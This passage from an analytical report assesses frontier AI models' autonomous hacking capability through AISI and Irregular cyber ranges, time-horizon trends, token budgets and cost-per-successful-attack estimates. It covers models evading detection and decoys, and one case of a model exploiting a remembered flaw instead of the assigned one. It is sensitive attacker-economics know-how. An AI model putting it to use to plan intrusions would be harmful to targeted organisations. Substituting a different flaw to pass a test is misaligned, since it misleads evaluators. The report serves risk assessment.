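Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. The difficulty labels were a poor guide to how hard the challenges were for the models. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular based the labels on predictions, and people may misjudge which problems are hard for a model. Only the Elite level was clearly harder than the rest, and Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

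Astra also found several zero-days during the tests. One, in a widely deployed database system, would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code. An attack on an ordinary copy of that browser would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

OpenAI claims stronger results in *Path to Astra* (2026). It says that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also reports that Astra went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to place Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. They do not necessarily conflict with Irregular's, since the targets differed. OpenAI describes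 the assessments as expert-led. If the experts steered Astra a lot, the results are evidence of what a skilled team can do with it rather than what it can do alone.

OpenAI is more cautious about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The score counts what the model achieved across five attempts at each flaw, and OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. This undermines the score as a measure of reasoning, but an attacker could use either flaw against an unpatched system.

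To reduce the problem, OpenAI collected 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. It reports that Astra achieved code execution on these far more often than Sol, with far fewer tokens, and used two zero-days in the process. This is better evidence of general skill than the perfect score, but it still comes from the developer.

The results for GPT-6 Cyber have some outside support. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, classified as high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Several generations of models had already searched Firefox, so the result suggests that a newer model can still find many flaws in heavily scanned software, a question the curl case left open. The model also helped the researchers build working exploits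 for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, as Business Today reports. In both cases people worked with the model, and nobody measured what they would have found without it.

### Measuring capability in hours of human work

Scores on different tests are hard to compare across years because each test eventually becomes too easy. Time horizons are meant to solve this by expressing a model's capability as the length of the tasks it can complete. The research organisation METR developed the method for software engineering, and others have applied it to hacking.

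Researchers begin by estimating how long each task takes a human expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the others, as it explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The researchers then run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A common choice is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. The model then succeeds at 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its time horizon is two hours at a 50% success rate but only 30 minutes at 80%, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

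Finally, the researchers plot the horizons of the leading models against time and fit an exponential curve:

H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five hacking benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a later study that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran with ten professional security experts.

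| Estimate | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, from late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, from 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, from 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The two most recent trends, 4.7 and 5.7 months, are fairly close given how much the studies differ. AISI's starts later, uses an 80% success rate and has its own tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded AISI's trend, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

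Reporting the doubling times to a decimal place overstates their certainty. When AISI recalculated its February estimate leaving out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But its estimate three months earlier had been 8 months, so this check captures only part of the uncertainty.

The horizons are even harder to compare between studies. Peters estimated a horizon of six minutes at 50% success for the best models of mid-2025. Lyptus estimated about three hours at the same success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026. A thirtyfold increase would take about two years at a five-month doubling time, but these models are less than a year apart, so much of the difference probably comes from the methods. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters lists giving models a single attempt at each task among the limitations of the earlier work.

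AISI and Lyptus both depend on suites of narrow tasks, and AISI's is almost too easy to measure Mythos Preview. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. A model with a true success rate of 80% on tasks of that length would have about a one-in-four chance of solving all six (0.8⁶). The suite therefore has too few long tasks to confirm with much confidence that the model's 80% horizon reaches eight hours, or to measure how far beyond that it extends. AISI says that without the token cap, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate horizons.

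More long tasks of the same kind would raise this ceiling but would not make the suite representative of real attacks. A 12-hour self-contained exercise differs from 12 hours inside a company's network, where much of the work is figuring out which machines matter. AISI says its trend does not show how these capabilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

AISI does not appear to have published a time horizon for GPT-6 Astra. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident it reported in August, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Its main new result, from December, is about a simulated network.

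### What an operator could delegate

These tests give a rough lower bound on what an operator can delegate. AISI measured its horizons using a simple agent, a small token budget and no human help, and an operator could improve on all three. The bound applies only to tasks like those tested, and only if the operator can get the model to cooperate. It does not hold if the model had memorised the answers to the tests.

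Even an unreliable model can save a skilled person time. Suppose an exploit takes an expert three hours to build, and a model succeeds half the time. If the expert lets the model try first and spends 20 minutes setting it up and checking the result, the expected time falls to 1 hour 50 minutes (20 minutes plus half of three hours). Exploits are quick to check because they visibly work or fail, but suspected flaws can take much longer, so false alarms could use up most of the time saved.

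A lower bound on how much work a crew can delegate to a model is not a lower bound on how much the model helps them, since they might have been able to buy the same exploit for less money. Sperisen and colleagues add that tests that cover only attack skills leave out whatever AI does for defenders.

The tests also leave out much of what an operator does. A ransomware crew has to work out which companies are both vulnerable and likely to pay, whereas a CTF gives the model its target. The exercise ends once the model finds the hidden text, so it doesn't test persistence, the ability to keep access for weeks while the victim changes passwords and replaces machines.

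Stealth is the only one of these skills with its own score. In a smaller set of Irregular's tests, Astra averaged 52% on evading detection and Sol averaged 51%, while Astra scored 100% on both network attacks and vulnerability research. This is weak evidence because the set had only 22 challenges across the three areas. If the result holds up, Astra, the newer model, improved least at the skill an attacker most needs against an active defender.

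Experienced attackers can supply some of what the models lack. Lee Klarich, chief product officer of the security company Palo Alto Networks, expects them to learn to use Mythos-like models more easily than defenders will, because they already specialize in how attacks work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

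## Tests of models on simulated company networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine skills that single tasks measure separately, so it comes closer to a real attack than a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge does. The model starts at one point on a simulated network with a goal, such as stealing a database, and has to work out all the steps in between.

### What a range adds to single tasks

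Folkerts, Payne and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* that isolated challenges miss parts of an attack, including the need to keep track of what has happened so far and recover from errors. On a range, unlike in a CTF, a password from the third machine may not be useful until the ninth, several hours later, and a clumsy command may crash a service that the model needs.

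A model's ability to recover from errors can matter more than its skill at individual steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each one 95% of the time. With a single try at each step, it completes the whole attack about 19% of the time (0.95³²). If it notices its failures and can retry each failed step once with the same odds, that rises to about 92%. The model loses this benefit if it doesn't notice a failure and builds its next steps on it.

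According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models often do well on individual tasks, such as writing code, but fail when they have to put tasks in sequence, follow a branching plan or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing only single tasks underestimates the risk. For models that fail in this way, such testing seems more likely to overestimate the risk, because it misses these failures.

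In a Hack The Box contest in April 2025, AI teams matched 403 human teams on easy one-step challenges, solving 19 of 20. The human teams did far better on the final multi-step challenges, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) cites a similar finding from CAIBench, a benchmark that includes ranges, in which scores on isolated tasks did not reliably predict success at whole attacks.

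AISI began with publicly available CTFs and then built its own ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the CTFs were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The ranges improved complexity and realism much more than they improved the representation of monitoring.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The network is divided into four subnets, which limit the machines an attacker can reach from any one of them. The attacker starts with initial access and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a 32-step attack chain, grouped into nine milestones. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the whole chain, and later raised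 the estimate to 20.

Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical machinery. In the Marlow Freight example, it would correspond to the saboteur attacking the warehouse rather than the customer records.

Models complete more steps on a range when they can use more tokens, so a fair comparison between generations gives each model the same number of tokens. Folkerts and colleagues tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest. Progress was slower on Cooling Tower, where the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps and no run got past the third.

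The number of steps completed overstates a model's progress through an attack, because the later steps take longer. The best single run in the study reached step 22 of 32 (69%), but AISI estimated at the time that those steps would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%).

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI ran it ten times in April 2026 with up to 100 million tokens per run, and it completed the attack three times. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 with the same token limit. If the three complete runs count as 32 steps each, the other seven averaged about 18.

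The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the part of the network used for ordinary office computing, so this failure gives little indication of how well it could attack industrial equipment. AISI then tested a newer version, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten runs are too few to rank these models. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, with a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more runs about a quarter of the time. But no earlier model completed a run, and models from two companies have now completed several, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

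Results from the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, provide some evidence that ranges measure something that single tasks do not. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model matched Opus 4.6 on single tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on ranges. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that a model could stall like this either because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long attack. AISI also treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than single tasks.

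Tests by private companies also show models completing longer attacks. Irregular reports that the average success rate on its CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-phase attack scenarios, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Cato Networks, a security company, gave GPT-5.5 a single instruction and a simulated office network, and the model gained administrator-level access in about 40 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain*. That run drew on lessons from six earlier experiments, so it doesn't show how quickly the model would get through an unfamiliar network. Cato warns against treating the results as evidence that the model can discover new kinds of attack.

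### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, helped review its security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the work took five months.

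The builders of a typical range plant a series of weaknesses that lead to the goal, so they know a solution exists. Zero Energy's builders planted none. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers considered likely attacks and put the design through a security review. If every model had failed, it might have been because no route existed. A success on Zero Energy is more informative than one on The Last Ones, because the model must have found a route that nobody planted.

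The network's corporate, management and research sections have separate account systems. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines). The models started from a machine with network access and standard hacking tools but no login. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems and gave them no hints. To prove they had succeeded, they had to produce the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can reuse.

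| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that reached the goal | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per success | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of model use per success | – | $429 | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

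GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor and cost 61% less per success. Its price per token is 20% lower, which alone would have reduced the cost from $429 to about $343. About two-thirds of the saving must therefore come from using fewer tokens or a larger share of cheaper ones, such as text that the model rereads.

AISI says that the Astra models approached the hardened services somewhat like researchers. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges. Those ranges may have given models less reason to do this, because existing tools can usually exploit a planted weakness.

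AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI had been raising its forecasts all year and that progress was still faster than it predicted.

The perfect scores are strong evidence that the Astra models can reliably break into this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But all the runs were on the same network, Zero Energy. If that network has one unusual weakness that both models can find, they would succeed every time and might still fail on most other hardened networks. Testing a model once on each of 12 different networks would give a much better estimate of how often such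 an attack works.

The pass-or-fail goal may also exaggerate the gap between Sol and the Astra models. A model that falls slightly short at one required step fails every run, while a model that can barely manage it may succeed every time. On Irregular's broader tests, Astra's success rate was a little over twice Sol's, which is a large improvement but a smaller gap than in the pass-or-fail results.

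AISI tested only the three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, so there is no direct comparison with Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* may still be right in describing the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths.

### Which way the test conditions push

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the versions OpenAI sells, but not what an attacker could do with an equally capable model that had no effective safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models with comparable abilities to appear during 2027.

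A misconfigured router in the range also made the attack easier. It let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says this amounted to starting from "assumed compromise", though still without login credentials. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside.

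This matters more for attackers who have to find their own way in, a stage the models skipped, than for those who buy a foothold from an access broker. Buyers might even get a working login, which the models did not have. The misconfiguration did not make the rest of the attack easy, since Sol failed every run, presumably with the same mistake in place.

AISI's own review missed the mistake, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The article also cites another outlet's summary as saying that the NCSC's review had found no complete route to the goal. Real networks have faults of this kind too, and few get as much expert attention as Zero Energy did.

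The range was easier to attack than a fully protected, fully updated network. AISI turned off a group of Windows security features because they worked badly with the software that simulated the machines. One of these, Credential Guard, keeps stored login secrets separate from the rest of the system. Attackers often collect such secrets as they move through a network, so turning it off probably helped the models. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, the machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. But the missing patches give an attacker little extra advantage over what they would have against a company like Marlow Freight, which leaves a known flaw unpatched for five weeks.

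The network's size and contents made it easier to attack in some ways and harder in others. A small network gives an attacker fewer machines to search but also fewer mistakes to find. There were no real users to report something odd or fall for a deceptive email. The network also lacked the old, half-forgotten systems that are often the easiest way into a real company. Haigh notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

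The lack of cloud services makes the results harder to generalise, but it does not clearly make the test easier or harder. Most organisations now use cloud systems to manage logins, so an attack on them would take a different route. In separate work, AISI found that a frontier model could uncover a five-step attack in a cloud system for less than £150 in tokens. The attack let an ordinary user reach other users' data, and AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. This is a single case and does not give a success rate, but it suggests that models can combine several small weaknesses in cloud systems as well as in office networks.

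The test's goal was also narrower than a whole attack. After gaining administrative control, a ransomware crew would still have to find the valuable data, copy it out, disable the backups and get paid. But the test covers much of the technically difficult part, since an administrator can usually read or change most of what is on the systems they control.

Other conditions held the models back. AISI switched off internet access, so the models could not look up recent vulnerabilities or download tools that a real attacker would have. AISI says better agent software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. It regards the results as a minimum and says the models can probably do more, given the novel behaviour it observed.

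The results are a lower bound on what the models can do under the test's conditions, but not on how often they would succeed against real companies, because several of those conditions favoured the attacker. Haigh says the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That seems fair, since many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, and an attacker who can choose between thousands of companies doesn't need a method that works on all of them.

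AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the results show autonomous capability rather than uplift.

### Networks that respond to the attacker

The most important limit of these tests is probably that the networks had no active defender. On AISI's earlier ranges, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or removed the intruder. A failed attempt therefore used up little more than time and tokens.

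If a security team were watching the network, a faster attack would be much more likely to finish undetected. Suppose the team is equally likely to catch an intruder in any given hour, and takes 24 hours on average. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would then finish undetected about 17% of the time, and one lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, about 53% of the time. Speed can partly make up for poor stealth, though a faster attacker might also set off more alarms per hour. Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, but defenders would also have to react in time to stop them.

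After its first tests of Mythos Preview in April, AISI said it would work on ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy included some automated protection but no real-time incident response. Mathur says AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and test models from both outside and inside the network. This would show how much the misconfiguration mattered, but testing whether the models can avoid being caught would still require a defender. Sperisen and colleagues also argue that evaluations should include active defenders.

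*Autonomous Adversary* compares three ways of running an attack on a Windows network with endpoint protection: the model works freely, follows a plan it has written itself, or follows an expert's plan. This comparison helps in studying uplift because it can separate the value of an expert's planning from the model's own ability, but measuring uplift directly would also require a group of experts working without AI.

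*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds AI agents that defend the network while another AI agent attacks it. Running the same attacker with and without these defenders isolates their effect. That effect would depend on how good the defending model is, and an AI defender may miss things that an experienced security team would notice, or the reverse.

Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3, told Kantrowitz in *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps* that AI attackers fell for decoys planted by defenders, such as fake login keys, 92% of the time, compared with 37% for expert human hackers. These figures deserve some caution because Horizon3 sponsored the interview and Antani did not specify which models produced them, but they are consistent with Irregular's finding that Astra was no better than Sol at evading detection.

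If each decoy worked independently at these rates, three decoys would catch an AI attacker almost every time and an expert human about 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³). A network with many decoys is therefore dangerous for both, and the gap between people and models matters most on networks with only one or two decoys.

Antani also says that the models recognised in 90% of cases that an item might be a decoy, but usually took it anyway. This suggests that they are better at spotting traps than at deciding how to respond. Ranges that never penalise a model for setting off an alarm would not reveal this weakness. An experienced operator might correct it, since the model has already done the harder part, which is noticing that something is wrong.

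## What a larger budget buys

An attacker who can spend more on model use can let each attempt run longer, make more attempts on the same target, or attack more targets at once. The crew targeting Marlow Freight could give one agent ten times as many tokens, run up to ten agents in turn until one breaks in, or send one agent against each of ten companies, Marlow and nine similar ones. How much the extra money helps depends on which option the crew chooses and whether anyone at Marlow notices the failed attempts.

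### Longer attempts

Extra tokens let an agent try another route after a dead end. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many older models soon stopped benefiting from more tokens because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. AISI and Irregular found that this changed around November 2025, and that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed.

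On AISI's single tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

AISI found the same pattern on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated corporate network, where going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought relative gains of up to 59%. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* relays AISI data in which Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 15.6 with 100 million, a 59% increase that covers only 18 percentage points more of the whole attack. AISI adds that the operator needs no particular technical skill to get this gain, so someone who can't improve the agent's software or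 spot its mistakes can still pay for a longer run.

When success rises with the logarithm of the token budget, each doubling of the budget adds the same gain but costs twice as much as the previous doubling. In the invented example below, each doubling raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, tokens cost $1 per million, and every attempt uses its whole budget.

| Token budget | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
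|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 10% | $50 | – |
| 10 million | 20% | $50 | $50 |
| 20 million | 30% | $67 | $100 |
| 40 million | 40% | $100 | $200 |
| 80 million | 50% | $160 | $400 |

In tests by AISI and Irregular, the cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew. Almost no attempts succeed with a tiny budget, but with a very large one, more of the money goes to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal error or is pursuing an approach that won't work.

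*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models under different spending caps on Cybench, a set of 39 CTFs. With a cap of $0.80 per attempt, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76% of them at $1.03 per solved challenge. Raising the cap to $2.10 increased its solve rate to 86%, but the additional challenges cost about $4.60 each. The higher cap raised Claude Opus 4.8's solve rate by 19 percentage points but GPT-5.5's by less than 3, because GPT-5.5 had already solved most of the challenges for less than $0.80.

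A better model can get as far as a longer run of a weaker one for less money. Opus 4.6 completed about 1.7 more steps of The Last Ones each time its token budget doubled. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens. If Opus 4.6 had kept improving at the same rate, it would have needed about 13 times as many tokens to match that, costing about $1,100. A run by Mythos Preview probably cost about $425, an estimate explained below.

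### Longer tasks and newer models

The returns look better when measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. Each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by a bit more than half. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. The horizon of a weaker recent model rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

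A low token limit distorts time horizons because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at each task with the time a skilled human takes, and found that a task twice as long needed roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A small budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and a failure may be weak evidence of the model's skill. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

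Newer models also gain more from large budgets than older ones do. For models released in the year before AISI's analysis, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. A 45-day doubling time would mean more than 250-fold growth in a year, so extending a trend from so few models very far would be unwise. Even so, tests with small budgets understate what a well-funded attacker could do, and the gap has probably been growing.

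### Why feedback matters

AISI found that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Poor medical advice doesn't produce an error message, so the model may get no signal that its answer needs changing.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* includes a more direct test of feedback, though not on hacking tasks. On a set of difficult academic questions, letting models answer repeatedly raised their success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 without it. But more tokens don't always help, even with feedback. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, nearly doubling an already large budget added just 0.3 points.

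A larger budget is likely to improve a model's ability to break into systems more than its ability to avoid detection. Breaking in provides unusually good feedback, because a login either works or fails. There is much less feedback on staying hidden, since an agent inside Marlow's network usually can't tell whether the IT contractor has seen an alert and is now watching what the agent does.

### The price of a run

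The most widely quoted price for an attempt at The Last Ones is $12,500. It comes from Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, who also gives $125,000 for all ten of Mythos Preview's runs. As Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, explains, Breunig multiplied the whole budget by the model's price for output:

100 million tokens × $125 per million = $12,500

But the budget also includes everything the model reads, and an agent reads far more than it writes. Input to Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens, so 100 million input tokens would have cost $2,500 before the discount for text that the model rereads.

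In July 2026, AISI put the price of a 100-million-token range run at about $85 for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, or $0.85 per million tokens. Opus's list prices per million tokens were $5 for input and $25 for output, so the great majority of the tokens must have been repeated text billed at a discount. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so a run with the same mix of tokens would have cost about $425. Breunig's figure is therefore about 29 times too high.

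AISI's estimate of $85 per run is a better figure to use than the £65 attributed to an NCSC blog post, because AISI says which models and how many tokens its estimate covers. The two figures are consistent, since £65 is about $85 at $1.30 to the pound. But AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which announces a post the two bodies wrote together, gives no price.

Neither price is for a completed attack. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, and neither did two cheaper open-weight models, GLM-5.2 (an estimated $46 per run) and DeepSeek V4-Pro ($1.19). The closest figure to the price of a completed attack is AISI's from Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168.

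Open-weight models can still cost much less for work they do reliably. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 1/45 as much. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and AISI notes that real costs may vary.

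### Whether a human expert is cheaper

After AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, Bowley argued that a human expert would do the same job for less. He estimated that the model cost $880 per run and, with three successes in ten runs, $2,900 to $3,500 per success. An expert who took 14 hours would have cost $1,750 to $2,625 at UK rates. But the 14-hour figure came from AISI's earlier paper on older models, and AISI's report on Mythos Preview had already raised the estimate to 20 hours.

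The $880 estimate is probably about twice the true cost. Bowley started from a run by Opus 4.6 that cost about $80, multiplied by five for Mythos Preview's higher price, and then roughly doubled the result because the later steps of the attack would need more tokens. But the $80 run had already used 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed in any run, so Mythos Preview could not have used more.

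The table corrects this and then updates the other figures. The last model row is based on the list price of Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model that costs twice as much per token as Opus, and on the assumption that Mythos 5 succeeds as often as the newer version of Mythos Preview did.

| | Price per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Bowley's estimate | $880 | 30% | $2,933 |
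| Mythos Preview, corrected price | $425 | 30% | $1,417 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | $425 | 60% | $708 |
| Mythos 5 | $170 | 60% (assumed) | $283 |
| Human expert, 14 hours | $1,750–2,625 | 100% (assumed) | $1,750–2,625 |
| Human expert, 20 hours | $2,500–3,800 | 100% (assumed) | $2,500–3,800 |

At the corrected price, the model was already cheaper in April than an expert who needed only 14 hours. An expert who needs 20 hours costs roughly 9 to 13 times as much as Mythos 5.

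The model's figures leave out the person who sets up each run and checks the result. Adding an hour of an expert's time per run, at $190, would raise Mythos 5's cost per success from $283 to $600. But the comparison also favors the expert by assuming that an expert always succeeds. It also uses rates for lawful work, and a criminal specialist may charge more or want a share of the ransom.

The model's advantage in speed is less clear. Bowley reports that the $80 run took around 10 hours to cover steps that would take an expert about 6. But an attacker can start ten runs at once more easily than they can hire ten experts at short notice.

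### Cheap failures

Irregular argues in Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* that a low success rate can hide a practical capability, because an attacker who can retry freely needs to succeed only once. It gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model:

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
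| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

Irregular says that challenges like these should count as practically solved. That seems right for an attacker who has a few thousand dollars and doesn't mind being noticed, but the estimates are uncertain. Irregular does not state the number of runs. One success in 24 runs would produce the 4.16% rate, and the true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%. That would put the cost per success between about $190 and $38,000.

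An attacker might also spend less than Irregular did. On the second challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average because the model stopped once it reached the goal, while failed runs could continue to the limit. If every successful run finished within $15, stopping all runs at $15 would cut the cost per success from $965 to about $360.

Irregular concludes that a task no model has solved after $10,000 of attempts is much better evidence of a real limit than one that testers abandoned after $2.

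### Repeated attempts on one target

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 83% over five attempts and 97% over ten. An attacker can therefore improve the odds with the same model by paying for more attempts, as long as the target stays the same.

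Independence is a strong assumption, though, because retries add nothing where a model fails every time. If a model had a 60% chance of breaching half of all company networks and no chance against the rest, its average success rate would still be 30%, but five attempts on one company would have only about a 49% chance of at least one success. Failures are correlated when they have a common cause, such as a skill the model lacks or an attack route the network doesn't have.

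Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on the same network, so the variation came from differences in what the model did rather than differences between targets. Retrying should therefore work fairly well on that network, though not necessarily on others.

Splitting a budget into several short attempts can raise the chance of success, but not if each attempt is too short to finish the task. In the invented example with the logarithmic law, sixteen independent attempts of 5 million tokens each would give an 81% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% for a single attempt of 80 million. But on The Last Ones, any number of 5-million-token attempts would presumably have failed, because no model finished with fewer than 30 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in an environment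 that keeps its state between steps. A network attack is such a task, since a second attempt may have to repeat everything the first one achieved.

### When failures can be noticed

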